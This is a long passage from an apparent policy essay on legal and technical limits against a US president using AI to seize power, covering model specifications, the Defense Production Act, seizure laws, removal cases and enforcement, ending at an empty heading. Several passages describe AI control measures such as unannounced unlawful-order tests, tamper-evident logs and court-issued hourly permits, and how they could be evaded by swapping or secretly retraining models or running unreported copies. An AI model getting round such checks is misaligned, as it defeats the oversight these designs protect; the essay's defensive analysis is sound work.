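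The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has no comparable section on seizing power. It requires models to comply with the law, and its general principles rule out mass surveillance and uses that erode participation in civic life. It also bars models from acting as self-appointed enforcers of law or morality, for instance by reporting users to the authorities. Under these rules a model should refuse to break into an election office's computers, but the rules give less guidance for when a president asks for a lawful plan to weaken a court.

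The government versions are harder to assess. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised model, so the public cannot assume that the rule on seizing power fully applies to it. Judge Lin found only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. OpenAI's document has no separate rules for government versions, so readers can't tell from it what the Pentagon's copy will refuse.

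Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, objects that a company can write, interpret and change such a document alone. In a constitutional state, different bodies do these jobs, and none of them can rewrite the rules for its own benefit overnight. The Pentagon negotiations support his point. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military use and kept two, but no one outside the company had a vote on which. A developer under more financial pressure, or with a chief executive closer to the president, might have kept none.

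Hall's objection concerns who controls the document, and a legislature can address that without writing the text. It could require developers to publish the specification for each government version, with classified details going to Congress. It could also require thirty days' notice of any change to the rules on seizing power, and let an outside body decide disputes about what those rules mean. A president could still press a company to change its text, but Congress or the public would be able to see the change.

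### Who can remove each condition

| Condition | Who can remove it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization requirement | Congress and the president together, or Congress over a veto | Usually months | The public, unless the executive ignores the requirement in secret |
| Spending ban | Congress, by not renewing it | Often within a year | Anyone who reads the budget; government auditors |
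| Several suppliers | The Pentagon | 180 days in its order to remove Claude | Suppliers, contractors and their staff |
| Divided command | A president who replaces the officials involved | Hours or days | The officials he dismisses |
| Contract terms | The supplier under pressure, or an agency that changes supplier | Three days in Hegseth's ultimatum | The supplier, though it may never notice a breach |
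| Law-following training | The developer, or a government that holds the model and can retrain it | Perhaps days or weeks | Engineers and testers |
| Model specification | The developer | At once | Readers of a published version; almost nobody for a secret one |

Law-following training is the only condition in the table that takes effect when an order is given without relying on another person, but it is also among the easiest to remove without detection. A retrained model can seem the same as the old one until someone gives it an unlawful order. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before they approve it. Congress could add unlawful orders to those tests, including orders to attack Congress, and have people outside the executive branch run them on the exact copy that the government uses. The testers would need to repeat the tests without warning after deployment,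 because an agency could pass with one model and then install another.

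## Set the terms on which the state may take control of AI developers

Outside testers can check an agency's copy of a model as long as the agency and the developer are separate, with their own records and staff. If the executive controls the developer, it also decides what the model learns, who tests it and who sees the results. A legislature therefore has to decide in advance how much control the executive may take over a developer, by what procedure and for how long.

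### From shared models to a national project

In the mildest form of state control, a developer voluntarily lets the government examine a model. An executive order addressed this arrangement in June 2026. The government learns what the model can do, but the developer can stop sharing. Under a licensing system, or a law with a shutdown power, the state can stop a developer from operating but does not run it. An equity stake gives the state votes at the company's meetings, and a compelled contract gives it part of the company's output. In a seizure, the state takes the computers and the model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In a single national project, the state merges the leading developers into one organisation.

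A president can skip the steps required for taking control of an AI developer. He may also get most of what a seizure would give him from a developer that agrees to cooperate because it fears losing federal contracts.

Public equity stakes in AI companies may carry risks that are easy to miss. In 2026, people discussed giving the public shares in these companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent stake with voting rights and board seats. That would give the public a real say in how a developer behaves, but the effect depends on who casts the votes. If the Treasury secretary does, the president, who can dismiss the secretary, gains great influence over the company without seizing it.

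After the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, three independent trustees voted the government's stake of nearly 80 percent. By contrast, the "golden share" that the government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 carries a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters, and the company's charter gives that veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president. A drafter who wants a public stake in an AI developer should start from the AIG trust. Non-voting shares would be safer still and would pay the same dividends.

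### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the terms. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

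The accord has no statutory basis and is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". All four layers deal with companies' conduct and do not restrain a government that uses their models.

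The accord might still have legal effect through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. The commission could argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the president's AI task force, so a voluntary promise may give the White House some leverage over the companies that made it.

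Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Ferguson, the federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary from the Anthropic dispute. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that they have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's reported charter also covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

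Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted. He created it without an act of Congress, and a president cannot give a task force powers that neither he nor its members already hold. So the Force can coordinate and advise, but it has no power of its own to license, fine or seize. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. Its members still have the powers of their own offices. The trade commission can demand documents from a company, and the Pentagon decides whose AI it buys, so a developer that meets the Force may face its regulator and one of its largest customers at the same time.

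An executive order of 29 September also directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The order covers only non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so it changes no act of Congress. But if Congress passed a law on "super intelligence" without defining the term, the executive's definition would be the obvious one for agencies to use.

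The administration also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money is part of a $350 billion request that depends on a party-line vote, and The Legal 500 saw no clear way for the request to pass when Congress adjourned before the midterms. A state with its own data centres would need much less from a developer, perhaps only a copy of the weights and a few engineers.

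### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is probably the first law a president would use to compel an AI developer, and Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding act, reproduced on govinfo, extended it from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law on 2 September. Unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again, most of its powers will lapse in December.

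They also lapsed for part of October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* predicted that the lapse would affect contractors most through the loss of priority ratings, which put government orders ahead of other work. These ratings come from Title I, which the president may use when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A rated order could require an AI developer to run the Pentagon's work on its computers before other work.

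Title I of the Defense Production Act does not let the state take over a company. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

It is less clear whether a rated order could force a developer to supply a different model from the one it sells. Commerce Department regulations allow a company to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is an item it doesn't supply, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The regulations also exempt goods that a company makes only for its own use, which might protect an unreleased model. But the executive branch wrote these regulations and can amend them.

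One part of the act that gets less attention lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump later revoked the order. Another such part lets competitors make voluntary agreements and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Trump used it for munitions makers in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. With the developers' consent, a president could use such agreements to combine their work into something close to a national project. The provision on voluntary agreements is one of four with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

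In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would limit the priority powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weak because the president himself declares national emergencies. The bill would also move decisions about financial aid from the president to other executive officials, and stop requiring an act of Congress for the larger purchases and subsidies.

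The expiry date gives Congress unusual leverage, because a president who wants to keep the act must ask Congress to renew it. Congress could add one sentence to the renewal that bars any order under the act from requiring a developer to remove a safeguard against unlawful use.

### Other routes to compulsion

Two older laws let the state take over a plant. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president may order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and may take possession of the plant if its owner refuses to supply them. A provision of Title 10 that dates from 1916 allows something similar in time of war or when war is imminent. Both require fair payment. Congress wrote these laws with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a model is an "article" and a data centre a "plant". A model built only for the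 Pentagon would fit the 1948 act better than one sold to the public.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign national has any interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. A separate clause lets him confiscate property, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. Several leading American developers have foreign investors, so government lawyers could argue that the act covers these companies and that compelling a "transfer" includes a transfer to the state. That reading would make the confiscation clause pointless, because the president could already take any property with a foreign shareholder.

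The Supreme Court made the broad reading harder still to defend in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports under this act does not include a power to impose tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency or president claiming a power of vast economic importance to point to clear words from Congress. The ruling does not mention AI, but the act contains no clear words about taking over an American company. The ruling leaves intact the power to block transactions, which could cut off a developer's foreign money or chips. The act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Whether the exemption covers model weights is an open question.

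Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, during a war or threat of war, close any facility for wire communication or put it under a government department, with compensation for the owner. For radio stations, a proclamation of national emergency is enough. Congress allowed President Wilson to take over the telephone and telegraph companies in 1918, and they stayed under the Post Office for a year. Section 706 might let a president cut data centres' connections, which would shut down most AI services. It is a poor basis for taking a model's weights, because training and storing a model are not communication.

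The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment is mainly a rule about payment, though it is often mentioned as an obstacle. It requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Trade secrets can count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so model weights probably do too. If a statute authorises the taking, a court will usually let it proceed and leave the owner to claim compensation afterwards. For a leading developer the bill could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would not force the president to ask Congress first, because a permanent fund pays judgments against the United States. Germany's Basic Law is stricter. It permits expropriation only under a statute that sets the kind and extent of compensation, so parliament has to consider the cost beforehand.

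| Route | What it permits | What it does not permit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting government orders first | Taking the company, its weights or its computers | Congress, by letting it lapse; courts, usually with deference |
| Plant-seizure laws of 1916 and 1948 | Taking over a plant after its owner refuses an order | Seizure without an order and a refusal | Courts; Congress, by repeal |
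| Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions with a foreign interest | Tariffs; probably taking an American company | Courts; Congress, by a resolution the president can veto |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or controlling communication facilities | Probably taking model weights | Courts; Congress, by repeal |
| Takings Clause | Nothing by itself, because it only requires payment | Taking without compensation | Courts can order payment but rarely return the property |

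### An order to seize a laboratory

Suppose a president announces during a war that foreign spies are about to steal a developer's best model. He orders the secretary of defense to take possession of the weights and the data centres, and soldiers and engineers arrive the same evening. The company sues the secretary and relies on *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

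The judge would start by looking for a statute. In 1952 the requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. That title has since lapsed. A president's best chance today would be the 1948 act, but he would first have to place a proper order and wait for the company to refuse it.

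Without a statute, the president has to rely on his constitutional powers. The company would argue that Congress has in effect forbidden the seizure, because it once granted a general power to requisition property, let it expire and kept narrower powers. The government would reply that the expiry is evidence only of Congress's silence, which would put the case in Jackson's zone of twilight. It would also argue that guarding a weapon from foreign spies is closer to a commander-in-chief's work than settling a strike is. The company probably has the better case, since the Court rejected Truman's claim to military necessity in the middle of the Korean War. But the outcome is less certain than in *Youngstown* and would depend heavily on how real the threat was.

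An AI company that challenged a seizure in court might not gain much by winning. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days later. The owners got back much the same mills. But an agency can copy a model's weights in hours, and 55 days may be enough to retrain the copy and put it to use. If the Court then ordered the government to return the weights, the company would receive a file it probably still had, and the government might still have its copy. The first court order therefore has to forbid copying and retraining with immediate effect. A statute should also require the government, if it loses, to destroy every copy and every model trained from one, and require an outside inspector to verify this.

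*Youngstown* also depended on owners who sued to get their property back. If a developer's board accepts a takeover, the company will not sue, and its customers and staff would struggle to show an injury that gives them standing to sue. A statute should therefore require congressional approval for a takeover even when the developer agrees to it.

### Safety laws that give the executive more power

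A law passed to control dangerous AI can give the executive the power to control everyone who uses AI. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The law allowed the president one extension of 90 days. After the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, until a group of investors took over the American business. The group included Oracle, whose co-founder is an ally of Trump. For a year, a large media company could operate in the country only because the president chose not to enforce the law.

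The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a president may shut down any model he considers dangerous. He could use this power against a developer whose model helps journalists search government records, or one that refuses a Pentagon contract. He might never have to issue an order, since a developer that knows it could lose its business overnight will be careful not to annoy him.

A drafter should therefore ask three questions about the Frontier Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, all proposed in 2026: who holds the key power, who can dismiss that person, and who can appeal. With a kill switch, the key power is ordering a system to be shut down. With a ban, it is deciding that a system counts as superintelligent, which a company that has spent billions on the model will dispute. In a more general law on frontier developers, it is any power to approve,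 delay or withdraw a model. Sponsors who have to reintroduce their bills in January can revise them to answer these questions better.

| Who holds the lever | Who can dismiss the holder | How a developer can appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Congress, by impeachment | A suit against the officials who carry out the order | He can threaten developers that displease him |
| A cabinet secretary | The president | A court, often after a review inside the department | The president can replace a secretary who refuses |
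| A multi-member commission | Probably the president, since *Trump v. Slaughter* | An appeals court | The president can replace its members one by one |
| A judge, when an agency applies | Congress, by impeachment | A higher court | Possibly too slow for a system that is spreading |

None of these works alone, but aviation law shows how to combine speed with review. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline at once if it finds an emergency. The airline can then ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that finding, and the board has five days to decide. Similarly, an agency could order a 72-hour halt to an AI system, which would end unless a judge extended it. The agency would have to show a specific danger from that system, and the developer or its security-cleared lawyer would see the evidence.

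Which systems these laws cover matters as much as the procedures they set. If a ban on superintelligence applied only to companies, the executive would have a legal monopoly on the most capable AI in the country. Similarly, a president could use a shutdown power that covered only commercial models to turn those off while keeping the government's own systems running. Both kinds of law should apply to government systems on the same terms, and someone outside the agency that runs a system should be able to request its shutdown.

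### One project or several

One argument for central control is security. A company cannot easily keep out a hostile state's intelligence service, whereas a government can vet every employee, guard the buildings and warn of an attack. Central control could also reduce the competitive pressure to neglect safety. A developer that stops for a month to fix a dangerous fault may lose customers to a rival that didn't stop, but a single national project would have no domestic rival. It would also leave fewer teams capable of making a catastrophic mistake.

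These benefits are smaller than they look. A national project would still race against foreign ones, and a rival state might speed up in response. If everything is in one place, a single spy could steal all of it. A government can also provide guards, vetting and intelligence to several private developers without owning any of them.

Leaving AI in private hands can also concentrate power. Some heads of leading developers face little resistance from their boards, and one of them could use an unreleased model for his own political ends before anyone outside the company knew it existed. But a private developer has competitors that may expose the misuse, and the state can prosecute its executives. If a president's subordinates run the only project, it has no domestic competitor, and the prosecutors answer to the same president.

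That difference favours several regulated developers over one national project, at least until the danger of theft or accident is clearly greater than the danger of a coup. Merging the developers would also make it harder to follow two of the rules Davidson and colleagues propose, which are to use several suppliers for military AI and to give wide access to the best systems. A central project would have to recreate both safeguards internally. It could log all internal use, give the legislature and outside auditors the same models the executive uses, and keep two teams that train their models separately and inspect each other's work.

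### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

The federal government has taken control of a whole technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the army's wartime bomb project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the commission ownership of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act's terms are a good starting point for an AI statute, partly because lawmakers can learn from the several that failed.

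Congress funded the atomic bomb through budgets that only a few of its leaders understood, and it debated who should control the technology only after the army had used the bomb. It then set aside a bill backed by the War Department that would have given military officers a large role, after many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Legislators would have less time to argue once a president controlled a superhuman AI. An AI statute should therefore forbid the executive from taking over a developer until Congress has passed a law that names the developer, the purpose and the budget. In an emergency, the statute could allow the executive, for thirty days, to guard a developer's buildings and block the export of its model weights, but not to run or copy the model.

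Five Senate-confirmed civilians led the commission, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That limit on removal might well fail today, so an AI board should not depend on it. A quorum rule would help. If the board had fewer than four confirmed members, the project could keep its systems secure but could not train, change or deploy a model. A president who dismissed the board would then halt the work he wanted to control. He could still ignore the rule, but his engineers and contractors would know he was breaking it.

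Congress gave itself better access to the atomic energy programme than it has to most secret programmes. It created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee became powerful, but it also came to promote nuclear energy and often pushed the commission to go faster. An AI committee needs its own technical staff and direct access to the models and usage logs, because the executive chooses what members hear in a briefing. Its members should rotate so that they don't spend their careers defending the project. Judges also need a way to test the executive's claims, such as a security-cleared expert who can run the same model and report to the court.

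Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the bombs that air force planes would carry. Truman refused to hand the weapons over to the military in 1948, but the act let the president order a transfer at any time. During the 1950s the armed forces gradually obtained most of the stockpile because they wanted to be ready to use it quickly. The same pressure would apply to AI. One body could hold the encrypted weights while another ran the computers, so that neither could start a new model alone. But a president could end that arrangement with one order unless the statute required a new law to change it.

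If the United States split control of a central AI project between two federal agencies, both would still answer to the president. Hiring a contractor could keep one half outside the executive. Under the Atomic Energy Commission, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. A private operator could likewise run the data centres while a public board held the model weights. Any misuse would then require the cooperation of the operator's staff, who could refuse. The government also opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and the two have long reviewed each other's designs. A central AI project would need similar review between its separate teams.

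The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no sunset clause. Congress did not allow private companies to own reactors under licence until 1954, or to own the fuel until 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and split its functions. Britain did better during the banking crisis of 2008. Parliament gave the Treasury power to nationalise failing banks for only a year, then replaced it with a permanent law that had more detailed safeguards. An AI statute could end state control after two years unless a new act extended it. It should also specify what happens to the models on that date, because a president could claim that they had become too dangerous to give back. The safest default is that the executive immediately loses the right to run them, even if the courts need months to decide who owns them.

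Returning an AI developer to private hands also requires rules, because a president can use the sale to reward supporters. In late 1995, Russia's government auctioned stakes in some of its largest oil and metals companies at low prices to a few bankers, several of whom then paid for President Yeltsin's re-election campaign. An AI statute could give the former owners the first right to buy, require an open auction if they decline, and bar the president's campaign donors from bidding.

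## Make the limits enforceable against a head of government

Suppose Congress has passed the revised prohibition and a president uses AI to break it. Someone has to find out, a judge has to rule the act unlawful, a court order has to stop or undo it, and the people responsible have to be punished. The investigators who normally gather the evidence, the prosecutors who bring the charges and the marshals who enforce the court's orders all belong to the executive branch, so they would have to act against the president they work for.

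### Discovery: who would find out

An inspector general audits a department from within for waste, fraud and abuse, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors general are the obvious people to examine the logs of a government AI system, but a president can dismiss them. After President Trump fired two in 2020, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring a president to give it advance notice and a reason for such dismissals, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 24 January 2025 he fired 17 more without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The two-sentence dismissal emails cited "changing priorities", and the agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's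 *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and lawfully fire them again 30 days later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", as Government Executive (2025) reported. A notice rule therefore gives Congress a month's warning only if the president obeys it. An AI statute should also require agencies to store copies of the system's logs outside the executive branch as the system creates them, so that firing the auditor would not hide what the system did.

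Whistleblowers face a similar problem. In March 2025 a federal judge held that Trump had unlawfully fired Hampton Dellinger, the special counsel who protects federal whistleblowers (Fortune, 2025). Within days an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and Dellinger dropped the case. Intelligence staff have a narrower route, through an inspector general and then the head of their agency. In 2019 a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president stalled on that route for weeks because the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from Congress. The complaint eventually led to an impeachment, and the inspector general who had handled it was among those Trump fired in 2020.

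Secrecy also protects the executive in court. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and this sometimes ends the case. Rozenshtein suggests creating an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. He concedes the agencies might capture such an official, but since January 2025 dismissal has looked like a more immediate danger than capture.

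### Automatic reports to Congress

The Lawfare agenda asks whether government AI could alert Congress to abuses, update committees in real time or comply automatically with subpoenas, but it leaves the design open. In the simplest version, whenever a system took an action on a statutory list, such as entering a court's network, separate software would record the time, the target, the order and who gave it. The AI would not have to judge whether anything was wrong. The record would go to the chair and the senior opposition member of a committee in each chamber, so the president's party could not suppress it. A model that decided what to report might catch abuses the list didn't cover, but it would also raise false alarms, and officials would learn to word their orders to avoid triggering a report.

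The main objection is that automatic reporting creates a security hole. A foreign intelligence service could tap any channel that carries secrets out of a classified network, and congressional offices are easier to break into than the Pentagon. An enemy who could forge reports might also paralyse an agency with invented scandals.

This is a good reason not to send Congress a live copy of everything. A narrower system could keep the full record encrypted inside the agency and send out only the category of each action and a cryptographic fingerprint of its record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The committee could then demand the record behind any entry and check that it was genuine. Hardware that lets data out but not in would keep intruders from using the channel to enter the network. An enemy might still learn something from the number and timing of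 reports, but there should be almost no reports of acts against American elections, courts and legislatures. An agency could also run an unreported copy of the model, so inspectors would need to compare the reports with how much computing power the data centre used.

The executive would also object on constitutional grounds. Since the 1990s the Justice Department has maintained that Congress cannot let executive branch employees give it classified information without their superiors' approval. Congress would have a stronger case if it made automatic reporting a condition of funding the system.

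### Decision: who can sue, and how courts treat the executive

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing is hard to prove when a programme is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. People whom the government secretly profiled with an AI system would face the same obstacle unless a statute required it to notify them afterwards.

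Under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), members of Congress usually can't sue merely because the executive has weakened their institution. A senator whose own files an AI agent deleted would have a better case. So would the Senate, but a majority loyal to the president might choose not to sue. The statute should therefore name a range of possible plaintiffs, including each chamber, state election officials and anyone whose data the system used, although Congress cannot give standing to someone who has suffered no injury. States may be the most useful plaintiffs because they run elections and have lawyers who do not answer to the president.

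Judges who reach the merits often defer to the president on national security. Rozenshtein traces this habit from the Civil War, when the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, to *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. He adds that the president's own AI may soon assess the threats that justify emergency powers. A judge who deferred would then be relying on the system whose use was in dispute. A statute could put the burden of proof on the government and require it to show the judge the system's logs. If the logs were missing without a good explanation, the judge could assume they would have hurt the government's case.

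The executive's lawyers can also protect officials before any case begins. The Lawfare agenda lists the growing use of Office of Legal Counsel opinions to "effectively immunize" doubtful acts among recent strains on the rule of law. In 2009, for example, Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had acted within the Justice Department's earlier legal advice. Courts also hesitate to convict someone for an act the government told them was legal. The statute should say that such an opinion is no defence for the forbidden acts unless Congress received it before the act took place. An official who had read that provision could hardly claim that the government had misled him.

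### Whether an AI oversight body can be independent

The unitary executive theory starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Its supporters conclude that everyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. Critics reply that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress creates the offices. The Supreme Court has moved between these positions for a century.

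| Case | Official | Could Congress limit dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| *Myers* (1926) | A postmaster | No, the president did not need the Senate's consent |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | A member of the Federal Trade Commission | Yes, because the Court did not regard the commission's work as executive |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | An independent counsel who investigated executive officials | Yes |
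| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of an accounting board with two layers of protection | No |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | The sole director of a consumer finance agency | No |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | A member of the Federal Trade Commission | No, and the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* |

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, without alleging misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on 29 June. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the president can answer to the people only if subordinates answer to the president. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor called this a theory of "unitary, total executive control", according to KPCW's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026).

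On the same day, the Court refused to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the board's protections because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Neither reading would help a new AI commission, which would have no comparable history.

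It is still unclear how far down the executive branch the president's power to fire people extends. In March 2026 a federal employment board held that neither it nor Congress may restrict the president's removal of two immigration judges. The full Federal Circuit agreed to review that decision in the autumn, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The judges' lawyer told CBS News that the government's argument might let the president fire every civil servant at will, which would include the engineers who run an agency's AI.

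The Congressional Research Service lists tools still available to Congress, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes. Quorum and supermajority rules restrain a president who needs a body's approval, but they can also stop a watchdog from acting. Trump's dismissals in January 2025 left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that a judge ordered the reinstatement of the two members who had sued, but that ruling came a year before *Slaughter*. An AI watchdog should therefore let any single member open an inquiry.

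Congress could make the watchdog more independent by placing it in the legislative branch. *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) allows people appointed by Congress to investigate and report. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. The president nominates its head for a 15-year term but cannot dismiss them. A similar office could test AI systems, read their logs and publish its findings, while courts decided whether to order a shutdown. If an agency refused to admit the office's staff, Congress could withhold the system's next appropriation, but under *Bowsher* it could not give the office the power to cut off the money.

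### AI for courts and legislatures

The Lawfare agenda suggests that preserving the constitutional balance may require faster development of AI for the other branches, especially the courts. It also raises the question of whether judges would still have reason to defer to the executive if AI gave them comparable expertise. A court's security-cleared expert could give the disputed order to the executive's model again to check whether the official account of the model's behaviour was plausible. Congressional staff could use AI to search millions of log entries for the few that matter, or to draft a narrow amendment within days of discovering an abuse.

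The executive could undermine this by pressuring a shared supplier. Congress and the courts therefore need their own contracts, budgets and computers, and their experts should have access to each model version that an agency uses against people inside the country. Both branches also need staff who understand the systems. Rozenshtein proposes restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and giving courts their own AI experts. He warns that legislators and judges may defer to the president even if they understand AI.

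Courts also have to protect their own work from errors. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff used AI that introduced mistakes. AI is safer for searching and testing evidence than for writing judgments. It would help a judge understand a case faster, but the judge would still need time to hear both sides.

### Remedy: stopping or undoing the act

Damages come too late for many of these acts, because money cannot rerun an election or restore deleted evidence. They are also hard to win. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages for official acts, and it has since made lower federal officials very difficult to sue for breaching the Constitution. The Lawfare agenda asks whether Congress should create a right to damages for people whose rights the government violates by using AI. Such suits would help individuals and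 might uncover evidence, but taxpayers would probably pay the damages.

An injunction can stop an act that is still under way. Until 2025, judges often issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country, not just the people who had sued, as McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Ends Use of Universal Injunctions* explains. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these orders probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge can still give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*.

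The effect depends on who sues. If an AI system strikes 50,000 people off the voter rolls and 200 of them sue, the judge may be able to restore only those 200. If the Senate sues over an intrusion into its server, complete relief for the Senate means ending the intrusion, which protects everyone who depends on that server. Class actions can protect larger groups, and a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the same citizenship order within two weeks of the *CASA* ruling. Since the ruling rests on the power that Congress has granted the courts, Congress could expressly let them suspend an unlawful AI system nationwide. The statute should also declare that a breach causes irreparable harm, so that plaintiffs do not lose on that point as the inspectors general did.

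Someone then has to carry out the order, but the federal marshals are part of the Justice Department, and a president can pardon an official convicted of criminal contempt of court, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. The Lawfare agenda raises the possibility of government AI that complies with court orders automatically. For example, the system could need a new digital permit every hour, from a server that the courts control, to use a listed function. A judge could then stop the system by withholding the next permit. This is safer than sending a stop signal, which an agency could block.

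A foreign enemy might attack the permit server to shut the system down, or steal the server's keys to keep an unlawful operation running. The permit requirement should therefore cover only functions directed at domestic institutions and exempt defences against foreign attacks. More than one court officer should have to approve each permit, and an appeals panel should be able to correct a mistaken refusal within a day.

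### An operation that ends in three minutes

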